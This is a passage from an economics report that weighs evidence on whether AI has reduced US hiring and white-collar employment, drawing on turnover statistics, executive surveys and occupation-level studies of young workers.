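It is also unclear how much technology contributed to the decline in routine jobs. In a later paper, *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu used a model of the labour market to estimate the effect of better automation. In their model, automation alone accounted for a relatively small part of the fall in routine employment and of the accompanying rise in low-paid service work and in people without jobs. Other economists have pointed to companies moving work abroad. The decline shows that an occupation can shrink a great deal without a rise in layoffs, but it is much weaker evidence that a new technology will cause this.

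### Whether a quiet decline stays quiet

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu argued in 2012 that the loss of routine jobs was concentrated in recessions, which seems at odds with a gradual decline through unfilled posts. Cortes and colleagues found the same pattern. Routine manual employment, relative to the population, fell in the downturns of the early 1980s, 1991, 2001 and 2007 to 2009, and did not recover in the expansions that followed. Office and sales employment grew through the 1980s but followed the same pattern from 1991.

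The bunching is compatible with the finding about entry. Factories and building firms had always laid people off in recessions and hired again when orders returned, but in the later recoveries they hired too few people to make up the loss. Recessions in this period lasted only 11 months on average, so hiring during the much longer expansions determined how many people ended up employed.

The recession pattern calls for caution because the date of a job loss is weak evidence of whether technology caused it. Construction and manufacturing shrink in almost every recession regardless of what machines can do, so some of the bunching may only reflect where routine workers were employed. The pattern also rests on four downturns, the largest of which followed a collapse in house building and lending.

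Even so, the attrition formula suggests that a decline through unfilled posts would involve more layoffs in a recession, because people quit less when jobs are scarce. In the Great Recession, monthly quits fell from 2.5 to 1.5 for every 100 American workers, according to Schoefer and Mercan. Suppose sales drop and a firm needs to be 10 per cent smaller within six months. If 2 per cent of its staff leave each month and it refills no posts, it will be 11 per cent smaller by then and can avoid layoffs. If only 1 per cent leave each month, it will be 6 per cent smaller and must lay people off to cut the rest. In Elsby and colleagues' model, firms that are already shrinking by attrition are also the closest to laying people off, so a fall in demand would cause some of them to start.

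A recession would also change what the statistics can show. Workers who lost their jobs would count as displaced under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' definition, which excludes people who are never hired because employers leave posts unfilled. Employers would mostly attribute the layoffs to lost sales, and many would be right. AI's effect would be easier to see once sales recovered, if employers hired roofers and nurses again but not bookkeepers. The United States has not had a recession since large language models came into wide use, so this is untested.

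## What employers report and what national figures show

American employers were laying off very few people in the autumn of 2026, which is consistent with Bostic's remark that AI had not replaced whole offices or departments. But they were also hiring more than at the start of the year, which fits less well with his account of employers leaving jobs unfilled.

### Hiring, quits and layoffs in 2026

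Every month, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers how many jobs they have open, how many people they hired and how many left. The figures below for October 2025 and February 2026 are from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover*. The October 2026 totals are from Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026), and that month's quits and layoffs are calculated from the rates in Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026).

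| Millions of people or posts | October 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job openings | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Hires | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| All separations | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Quits | 2.9 | 3.0 | about 3.3 |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.9 | 1.7 | about 1.6 |

The Bureau's figures are first estimates that it later revises, so small differences mean little. The layoff rate in October 2026 was 1 per cent of employees, near its historic low. If employers were dismissing workers on a large scale to replace them with AI, the effect would appear in this rate.

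In February, employers hired 96 people for every 100 who left, and in October they hired 104. Hires include people who take newly created posts, so these figures don't show the share of vacated posts that employers refilled. If some employers were leaving more posts empty by October, others more than made up for it by creating new ones.

Bostic left the Atlanta Fed in February 2026, and his description fits that winter better than it fits October, when he spoke. The openings rate, the share of all jobs that are vacant, fell from 7.5 per cent in March 2022 to 4.0 per cent in December 2025, but had risen to 4.6 per cent by October 2026.

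Job openings recovered in October. They rose by 214,000, according to Irwin, with increases of 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services, so openings in all other industries combined must have fallen by 56,000. The increases in finance and professional services were unexpected because those industries employ many of the people whose work AI seems best able to do, which gives employers there more reason than most to leave posts empty. A one-month rise in openings can easily reverse, though, and the hires rate for the whole economy stayed at 3.4 per cent.

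### Few new jobs, and few people looking for them

The payroll figures look worse. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, reports that economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. The government also cut its estimate of September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000. A loss of 6,000 is well within the survey's margin of error of more than 100,000, so employment may have grown or shrunk slightly in November, but either way growth had nearly stopped.

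Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the biggest losses were in leisure and hospitality, which lost 31,000 jobs, and transport and warehousing, which lost 13,000. One would not expect to see the effects of language models mainly in these sectors. Financial firms also cut jobs, while health care, manufacturing and construction added them. Rainey credits part of the growth in manufacturing to investment in AI.

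Unemployment nevertheless fell from 4.3 per cent in January to 4.0 per cent, whereas a sharp drop in job finding would have raised it. The fall makes the labour market look stronger than it is, however, because the labour force had shrunk by a million people in twelve months. If all those people had stayed in the labour force and failed to find work, unemployment would have been about 4.6 per cent. That is an extreme case, since people also retire or leave the country, and Brown notes that fewer immigrants are arriving.

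Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had described the same balance in February in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). He said that job creation and labour force growth had both been near zero over the previous year.

Economists drew opposite conclusions from the November figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called them "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wanted work had it and employers could find few idle people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw an economy stuck with "little hiring and little dynamism".

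Wages help to decide between them. If employers were competing for scarce workers, pay should be rising quickly. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, and Long said wage growth was the lowest in more than five years. So demand for workers was probably weak as well as supply. Bostic's account would explain weak demand, but so would a rise in employers' other costs. Wages may also be held down because few people are changing jobs, since many get their largest rises by moving to another employer.

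### Small effects in the research so far

In November 2026, four economists on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board reviewed the evidence on AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They judge that AI's effects on the labour market "so far appear small and somewhat mixed", with some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They add that "most of the transition is likely still ahead of us", which agrees with Bostic about both the present and the future. The views are their own, not the Federal Reserve's.

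The paper came out on 12 November, but Carollo and colleagues did most of the analysis in June, so it doesn't cover any change in hiring over the summer and autumn. This matters more for the most exposed occupations, where employers may respond to a new AI model within months, than for national employment, which changes slowly.

The effects were small partly because most firms were using AI only lightly or not at all. Productivity data provide another check that doesn't depend on what managers say about their motives. If AI were doing the work of many people who had left, output per worker would jump. US productivity growth has picked up, and after the November report Andrew Husby, an economist at BNP Paribas, described the economy as settling into slow job growth, with productivity making up for more of the shortfall. But Carollo and colleagues find that the improvement mostly began before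 generative AI spread, and that AI's contribution still looks small.

This is good evidence against large-scale replacement, but it doesn't rule out a modest amount. If AI had taken over the work of one worker in 200 during the past three years, output per worker would have grown about 0.17 percentage points a year faster, too little to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth.

### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

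Eleven days after the Federal Reserve paper, Irwin and Brown (2026) reported a much larger figure in *1m+ missing jobs*, an article for the news site Axios. They wrote that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it should have had. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. Their researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place", which is very close to what Bostic had said six weeks earlier.

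The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to 2026. On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, from about 32.6 million. The other 800,000 or so missing jobs did not exist in April 2023 either, but employers would have created them if the earlier growth had continued.

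The 1.5 million estimate depends on the path assumed for white-collar employment. The whole gap would disappear if that employment had been due to grow about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before. Some slowdown was likely anyway, because the labour force has stopped growing. But a general shortage of workers would not explain why the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023 while white-collar work shrank. This contrast is stronger evidence than the 1.5 million estimate because it does not require an assumption about what would have happened.

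Besides AI, the researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom as causes. The boom can explain why employment fell from its 2023 level. It explains the gap less convincingly, because a firm that corrects its overhiring should return to its old path, not end up well below it. It could end up below if managers overcorrected, or if higher interest rates had meanwhile made expansion unattractive. Interest rates are the stronger alternative explanation. They rose in September 2026, and the Federal Reserve was widely expected to raise them again in December.

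The timing also counts against the AI explanation. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and employers are unlikely to have reorganised enough work around it by April 2023 to start cutting white-collar jobs. AI could have prolonged a decline that began for other reasons. The 1.5 million missing people equal 0.9 per cent of American employment. If AI had done all their work, it would have added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Neither the productivity figures nor the payroll figures can rule that out.

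### What executives in four countries report

National statistics don't record why a firm left a post empty, but its executives know. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest survey to ask them. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers put the same questions to senior managers at nearly 6,000 firms, including about 1,000 in the United States, 2,000 in Britain, 2,500 in Germany and 600 in Australia. The American part belongs to the Atlanta Fed's monthly survey of executives, so it was available to Bostic while he was in office. In the United States and Britain, recruiters telephone the firms to confirm who is answering, and nobody is paid to take part.

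The executives reported how AI had affected the number of employees at their firm over the past three years, choosing among five answers that ranged from a cut of more than 5 per cent to an increase of more than 5 per cent. To turn the answers into numbers, Yotzov and colleagues counted a change of more than 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent and a smaller change as 2.5 per cent. The survey's definition of AI also included robotics and autonomous vehicles, although the most common use was generating text.

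| | No effect on jobs, past three years | Average effect, past three years | Average effect expected, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| Britain | 89% | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | smaller than in the US and Britain |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | smaller than in the US and Britain |
| All four | over 90% | about zero | −0.7% |

This is the best support for Bostic's claim that large-scale replacement has not happened. A cut of 0.09 per cent across all 160 million American workers would be about 140,000 jobs over three years, less than a tenth of the missing white-collar jobs over nearly the same period.

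The two numbers may be closer than they look. Executives can count the clerks they decided to do without, but they may not count the teams they would have set up without AI. The survey also leaves out firms that have closed or not yet opened. Even so, AI could account for most of the missing jobs only if executives had overlooked nine-tenths of its effect on their own payrolls.

Firms' expectations for the next three years are quite different. Eighteen per cent thought AI would reduce their employment by up to 5 per cent, and another 8 per cent expected a larger cut. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that the average expected reduction of 0.7 per cent amounts to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028.

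Judging by the executives' own answers, that total is probably too low. Yotzov and colleagues explain in a June 2026 presentation that the average weights each country by the number of firms that replied. Germany therefore counts for more than twice as much as the United States, despite having less than a third as many workers. The American executives' expectation alone, applied to 160 million people, would mean 1.9 million fewer jobs.

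These forecasts warrant caution. Yotzov and colleagues confirm the executives' good record on the year ahead, but the executives' three-year predictions about AI are untested. In Britain, the biggest expected cuts were in wholesale and retail, at 2 per cent, and in hotels and restaurants, at 1.8 per cent, while information and communications firms expected the largest productivity gains. This pattern differs from what AI exposure scores would suggest. British firms that had been growing also expected smaller losses from AI than other firms did, so some executives may be blaming AI for cuts they would expect anyway.

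The direction of change is easier to trust than the size. When British firms answered the same question in early 2025, they expected AI to lower employment by 0.8 per cent over three years. Less than a year later, they expected AI to lower it by 1.4 per cent.

American employees disagree with their managers. In December 2025, about 3,000 of them answered similar questions, and on average they expected AI to *raise* employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent over the next three years. Managers should know more about hiring because they make the decisions, but employees may notice sooner when a tool fails at much of what it is meant to do.

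### Fewer hires or more departures

The survey by Yotzov and colleagues also asked some firms whether the staff cuts they expected would come from hiring fewer people or from more existing employees leaving. The firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people.

The two-thirds figure covers only Britain. The Bank of England put the question to half of the firms it surveyed in January 2026, or a sixth of the British sample, and only those that expected AI to reduce their employment answered it, probably around a hundred firms. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from NBER, the American research organisation that issued the paper, gives the figure after describing all four countries and does not mention the restriction, so readers could easily take it for an international result.

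American firms might well answer differently, because employers can generally dismiss people more easily in the United States than in Britain and so have less reason to wait for resignations. The British answer therefore supports the mechanism Bostic described but does not show how much of it to expect in Atlanta.

A regional survey by the New York Fed (2025) gives more direct evidence about American hiring. It found that about 12 per cent of service firms using AI had hired fewer people because of it in the previous six months. Nearly a quarter of firms that planned to use AI in the months ahead expected to hire fewer people. The reductions were concentrated in jobs that require a degree. In a similar survey by the Dallas Fed, 10 per cent of executives said AI had reduced their need for workers.

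These answers can be consistent with nine in ten executives reporting no effect on employment. If a service firm of 200 people hires 38 instead of 40 because of AI, its headcount is only 1 per cent lower, and its chief executive may reasonably call that no effect. Bostic said he was seeing small reductions like this, though seven in eight of the service firms using AI did not report one.

A year later, the New York Fed's economists repeated the exercise for businesses in New York and northern New Jersey and summed up their findings in the title *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

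### Large firms and small ones

The Atlanta and Richmond Feds also work with Duke University to survey finance chiefs. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the survey's researchers say they questioned 734 senior financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, through the regular survey and extra panels, including one from the stock exchange company Nasdaq. Like Yotzov and colleagues, they asked the executives which changes in employment, revenue and productivity they attributed to AI, instead of inferring AI's effect from company results.

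Large firms in this survey expected AI to reduce their employment, while small firms expected it to help them grow. Yotzov and colleagues similarly found that larger firms in Britain expected bigger job losses. The difference makes sense if firms shrink mainly by leaving posts unfilled, which is easier in a large team than in a firm that has two bookkeepers and needs at least one.

A count of firms can be misleading because most firms are small. If the large firms cut enough people, total employment could fall even though a majority of firms expected growth.

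*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes AI adoption at these companies as widespread but shallow. The gains seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. Ocean Solutions, which used the hours it saved to take on clients, would be a typical case. A firm that gains this way has no immediate reason to leave jobs unfilled.

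Baslandze and colleagues also find that executives perceive larger productivity gains than their firms' measured results show. The benefits may take time to appear in the accounts, or the executives may be overrating their tools.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Widely reported announcements of job cuts "because of AI" are a poor guide to either of Bostic's claims. At the October 2026 rate, American employers lay off or discharge about 53,000 people a day, so an announcement of 5,000 AI layoffs equals about a tenth of one day's total. By Gartner's count, few layoffs in late 2025 had any link to AI.

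The stated reason may also be wrong. A chief executive whose sales are falling would rather tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient. Another who has replaced people with software may call it restructuring to avoid frightening the remaining staff or attracting politicians' attention. So a count of announcements could be too high or too low, and it leaves out people companies decided not to hire.

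Surveys of jobs lost and gained through AI give conflicting results. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a license to reduce headcount* reports research by the bank Morgan Stanley in a handful of industries, including cars, retail and property. American firms put jobs lost because of AI at 17 per cent and new hires at 19 per cent, a small net gain. Australian firms reported 24 per cent lost and 20 per cent gained, whereas in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues Australia had the most positive result of the four countries. The two surveys covered different industries and used different questions.

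The New York Fed found in 2025 that about the same share of service firms expected to lay people off because of AI as a year earlier, but that very few had gone on to do so. No manufacturer reported any such layoffs in either year. Executives who expect to need fewer people may therefore be early or wrong, including those who gave the three-year forecasts in the larger surveys.

### Other reasons for leaving a post empty

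In late 2025, Bostic listed technology as only one of four causes of weak hiring, and most of his bank's contacts blamed costs. An employer facing higher prices for materials and health insurance may leave a clerk's job unfilled and ask the remaining staff to cover the work with a chatbot. That employer could truthfully give either costs or AI as the reason for hiring less.

A different kind of explanation is the long decline in job changing described by Bruce Fallick of the Cleveland Fed. It began decades before language models and lowers hires and separations together without reducing employment. Economists at Hiring Lab found that employment still grew because separations had been falling faster than hires, whereas firms that shrink by attrition hire fewer workers than they lose.

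The data can partly distinguish these explanations. A decline in job changing should reduce both quits and hires, but quits rose between October 2025 and October 2026, so it cannot be the main reason for that year's changes. Separating the effect of AI from that of costs requires comparing occupations. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that workers exposed to AI are taking longer to find new jobs but are not leaving jobs faster.

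### Whether firms that buy AI hire more

Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to businesses, examined spending on AI and found that firms that had adopted it were hiring more than firms that had not. This seems to contradict Bostic's forecast, but firms do not adopt AI at random, so AI may not be the reason for the difference in hiring.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can make AI appear to create jobs even if it reduces employment growth at every firm that adopts it. Of 20 imaginary firms, ten would increase employment by 8 per cent a year without AI and ten would reduce it by 2 per cent. Growing firms have more money and more reason to try new tools, so suppose that eight of them adopt AI, compared with two of the shrinking ones. If AI lowers employment growth by one percentage point at each firm that adopts it, the ten adopters grow by 5 per cent on average,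 while the other ten average zero growth.

Comparing the same firms before and after they adopt AI only partly helps to show whether AI leads to hiring. A firm may buy AI in the month it wins a large contract and also hire people for that contract, so growth may explain both, or the hiring may lead to the AI spending. Ramp also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI tools for finance departments, and the customers of one card company do not represent American employers as a whole. These limitations do not show that the result is false.

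Researchers who studied this problem more carefully have not settled it either. Hampole and colleagues found that companies that adopted AI, mostly older systems, grew faster, while Raymond and Dillon found that companies that adopted Copilot hired fewer technical staff.

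## Which workers find fewer openings

When employers leave posts empty, it hurts people looking for work, especially those looking for their first job. Studies comparing firms that use AI with other firms have reached conflicting results, so many researchers compare occupations instead. They test whether bookkeepers and programmers have had more trouble finding work since late 2022 than roofers and nurses.

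### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Suppose unemployment rises from 3 to 5 per cent among bookkeepers and from 6 to 6.5 per cent among roofers. If the general state of the economy added half a point to both rates, that leaves 1.5 points for AI to explain:

estimate = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that changes both groups' rates equally, but it measures AI's effect only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without AI. Bookkeepers and roofers differ in many other ways, and AI was not the only thing that changed in 2022.

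The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Businesses mostly told the regional Reserve Banks that AI had affected employment little so far, and Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) bases its case on these reports. One IT services firm in the Boston district, however, had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Because they employ many programmers, these cutbacks can look like an effect of AI.

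Researchers also disagree about which occupations are exposed to AI. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated how much language models could speed up each task in an occupation. The AI company Anthropic counts the tasks people give to its Claude models. The economist Michael Webb measured how much an occupation's tasks overlap with AI patents, in work that predates chatbots. An occupation can rank high on one of these measures and in the middle on another.

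The method can also exaggerate job losses. If young people hold 1,000 exposed jobs and 1,000 other jobs, and 100 fail to get exposed jobs and take other work instead, the totals become 900 and 1,100. Exposed employment is then 18 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with other employment, even though the same number of young people have jobs.

### Longer searches rather than more layoffs

The most direct test of Bostic's account comes from Barış Kaymak of the Cleveland Fed, who reported in November 2026 that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. Movements into and out of unemployment show that this happened because workers searched longer for jobs, not because more of them lost jobs.

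One would expect this if employers were filling fewer posts in exposed work, but it doesn't show that they did so because of AI. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and graduates began to lose their advantage in finding work long before chatbots. Kaymak had studied this with Alexander Cline. According to Business Journal Daily, he told an audience that recent graduates used to spend less time unemployed than people with only a high school education, and that this had been changing since 2000.

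In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) estimate how much AI-exposed workers contribute to the national slowdown. They separate people with stable work histories from people who are often unemployed. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points among the stable workers and by only 2 points among the others. Stable workers' rates fall more in every recession, but the difference between the two groups' declines had never been this large. Since 2023, the declines have been largest in occupations exposed to AI.

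Few unemployed people belong to this group, though. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, calculate that exposed workers account for at most a third of the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which people leave unemployment, while workers with low exposure account for about half. If AI caused all of that third, the flow formula and national job-finding rates given earlier imply that it raised unemployment by roughly 0.2 percentage points. The paper measures exposure with Webb's patent score, which may not be a good guide to what language models can do.

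*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco at the Dallas Fed, found that fewer young people were moving straight from outside the labour force, for example from college, into exposed jobs. The share of young newcomers who found such a job in their first month fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023. But unemployed people aged 20 to 24 from exposed occupations found work about as fast as other unemployed people. The data came from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, up to September 2025.

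Atkinson and Yamco did not sort unemployed people by exposure to AI, because the survey records a person's last job rather than the job they want. A computer science graduate who has only worked in a café counts as an unemployed café worker. She raises measured unemployment in a low-exposure occupation, so the gap between exposed and other occupations looks smaller than it is. If Kaymak's comparison has this weakness, it understates the effect on newcomers.

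It is still unclear whether newcomers or experienced job seekers have lost more. Borovičková and Macaluso found that newcomers' chances of finding work fell only modestly, and by less than those of people who had lost or left jobs. The two banks used different exposure scores and data that ended at different dates, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Layoffs may also have contributed to higher unemployment. *Climbing the employment ladder tough when bottom rung is broken*, a May 2026 Dallas Fed analysis by Cheremukhin and Rincker, examines the rise in unemployment from 3.7 per cent in December 2023 to 4.5 per cent in November 2025. In their simulation, slower hiring alone would have added 0.49 percentage points and more firing alone 0.40. They argue that layoffs look low only because an older workforce changes jobs less, and that firing has risen relative to that long-run trend.

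Cheremukhin and Rincker did not sort workers by AI exposure, so they and Kaymak could both be right if firing rose about equally in all occupations. But Cheremukhin and Rincker's result makes it hard to blame the rise in unemployment on unfilled posts alone. They suggest that some firms hired too many people in 2022 and have been shrinking by not refilling posts. Bostic described the same behaviour, but their explanation for it is overhiring unrelated to AI.

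### Young workers in payroll records

Payroll records cover people who have jobs, so they avoid the problem of classifying unemployed people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou's score.

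From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

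Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so changes in their employment have little effect on the total. Employment for all ages combined grew by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 6 per cent across the sample.

The gap came from hiring, since young workers' separation rates fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention research by Hyman and colleagues that points to more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

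A general hiring slump could produce some of this pattern without AI. People often enter exposed occupations at 22 or later, after a degree, so the number of young people in those jobs drops quickly when hiring slows. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, where people start younger.

They also used Anthropic's records to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 10 per cent more in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. The association was weaker for older workers, and working with Claude had no similar association with job losses. Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence that AI is involved.

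Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tested rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows growth in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, at firms that ADP has followed since 2018.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap at ages 22–25, percentage points |
|---|---|
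| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, but the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. Leaving out technology firms doesn't remove the gap either.

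Adjusting for education halves the gap. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is closer to the truth. The smaller figure is the better estimate if graduates have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. With all three adjustments, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the gap could be zero.

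Occupations exposed to AI had also boomed in the pandemic. Young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. Their relative employment has since fallen by about another 17 points, which is more than a correction of the pandemic boom should have produced.

The biggest doubt is whether ADP's customers represent the country. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, and the smaller figure is not statistically different from zero. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial firms, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, however, the Census Bureau found that young people's employment grew much faster in exposed occupations. Some young people whom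 banks and software firms turned away may have found office jobs in hospitals, schools and government. Part of the difference between the two sources may also come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

### Junior staff at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) combined exposure to AI with evidence of which firms were using it in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They studied 285,000 American firms and 62 million workers from 2015 to early 2025, using LinkedIn profiles and nearly 200 million job advertisements. They searched the advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT", then used a language model to pick out jobs for people who would bring generative AI into the firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one such job.

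About 10,600 firms qualified as adopters, making up under 4 per cent of the sample but employing 17 per cent of the workers. Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9 per cent at adopters, relative to the others, within six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Junior employment also fell by about 10 per cent relative to senior employment within the same firm, so trouble affecting the whole firm is an unlikely explanation.

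The decline was in junior jobs with high exposure to AI. Junior separations fell, but hiring fell by more. Raymond and Dillon found a similar pattern at companies that adopted GitHub Copilot.

However, the relative decline began in the first quarter of 2023, when most of the firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger call adopters had not yet advertised for anyone to install AI. Many of them could hardly have automated junior work by then. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead measured time from each firm's first such advertisement, junior employment began to fall about three quarters later, a more believable delay, and was 8 per cent lower after eight quarters. To explain the early decline, they suggest that firms stopped hiring in anticipation of what AI would do, like the employers whom Bostic described in February.

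More than half of the adopting firms are in information or professional services, and something else that happened in 2023 could have made them cut junior hiring in exposed jobs. Employees' use of chatbots without a plan from the firm doesn't count as adoption in this study, which probably makes the measured effect too small.

### Job advertisements and Anthropic's research

If AI reduces hiring, employers should also be advertising fewer of the jobs exposed to it. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a September 2026 Dallas Fed paper by Dodini and Smith, tested this with millions of online job advertisements in Texas. They measured exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that people were already automating with Claude. They compared occupations within the same industry to avoid mistaking a slump in the technology industry for an effect of AI.

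By early 2025, an occupation with 10 percentage points more automatable tasks had about 8 per cent fewer job advertisements than it otherwise would have. Ten points is a large difference. Nearly 5 per cent of medical records technicians' tasks are automatable, which implies about 4 per cent fewer advertisements than for a job with no automatable tasks. Firms that existed throughout the period cut advertisements about as much as the whole market did, so new firms with small staffs do not explain the fall.

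Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced all online job advertisements in Texas by 1.8 per cent in 2024 and 2.6 per cent in 2025. These figures do not measure hiring, and online listings cover construction, farming and personal services poorly. AI may also make advertising so easy that employers post jobs they have little intention of filling, which would hide part of any fall in demand for workers.

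Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They saw no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting jobs in those occupations fell by 14 per cent in relative terms, a result they call barely statistically significant. They caution that young people may have stayed in their old jobs or changed careers, or that the survey may have recorded job changes wrongly. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected a chart of these rates in which the labels for exposed and unexposed workers were swapped.

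Anthropic sells Claude to employers, so it has an interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs. That interest could push the result either way, since customers may like a tool that saves labour while voters and politicians may not. Dodini and Smith's exposure score and part of the Stanford analysis also draw on Anthropic's usage data, so these studies are less independent than they look.

Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reports that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Over the same period, its use of AI agents grew to six hours of agent work for every hour an employee worked. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy and less on technical expertise. Junior hiring could have shrunk as a share without falling in number, and few employers use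 AI as heavily as an AI developer does.

### Graduates looking for work in 2026

If AI is closing off first jobs, the graduates of 2026 should have had unusual difficulty finding work that summer. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested this using Current Population Survey data on people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

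Graduate unemployment did not jump, nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added the "sidelined unemployed", their term for people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. This raised the graduate rate by nearly two percentage points, but 2026 was still not significantly worse than earlier years.

This is strong evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate hiring. It is recent and includes people who have never had a job, whom a comparison by last occupation would miss. It is weaker evidence against a gradual decline. If AI had already raised graduate unemployment by 2024 or 2025, 2026 would look normal compared with those summers. The survey also includes so few young graduates that it could miss a moderate increase.

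Other evidence suggests that graduates' difficulties predate generative AI. The personal finance site Money found in New York Fed data that recent graduates have had higher unemployment than the workforce as a whole since 2018. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. By its calculation, 85 per cent of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly.

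These figures don't rule out an effect of AI. An occupation can grow by adding experienced people while hiring fewer beginners. Graduates who can't find office work may also take jobs in shops and restaurants, which would raise unemployment among young people without degrees.

Timing is a more serious objection. The Harvard economist David Deming calculates that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to Evisions' *HEat Index, Issue 119*, a newsletter on higher education. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data partly support this. Across all their firms, junior and senior employment began to diverge in mid-2022, but the difference between adopters and other firms dates only from 2023.

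Deming thinks remote work is the more likely cause. Firms may be less willing to take on beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. The same newsletter cites a New York Fed estimate that remote work explains 64 per cent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do from home.

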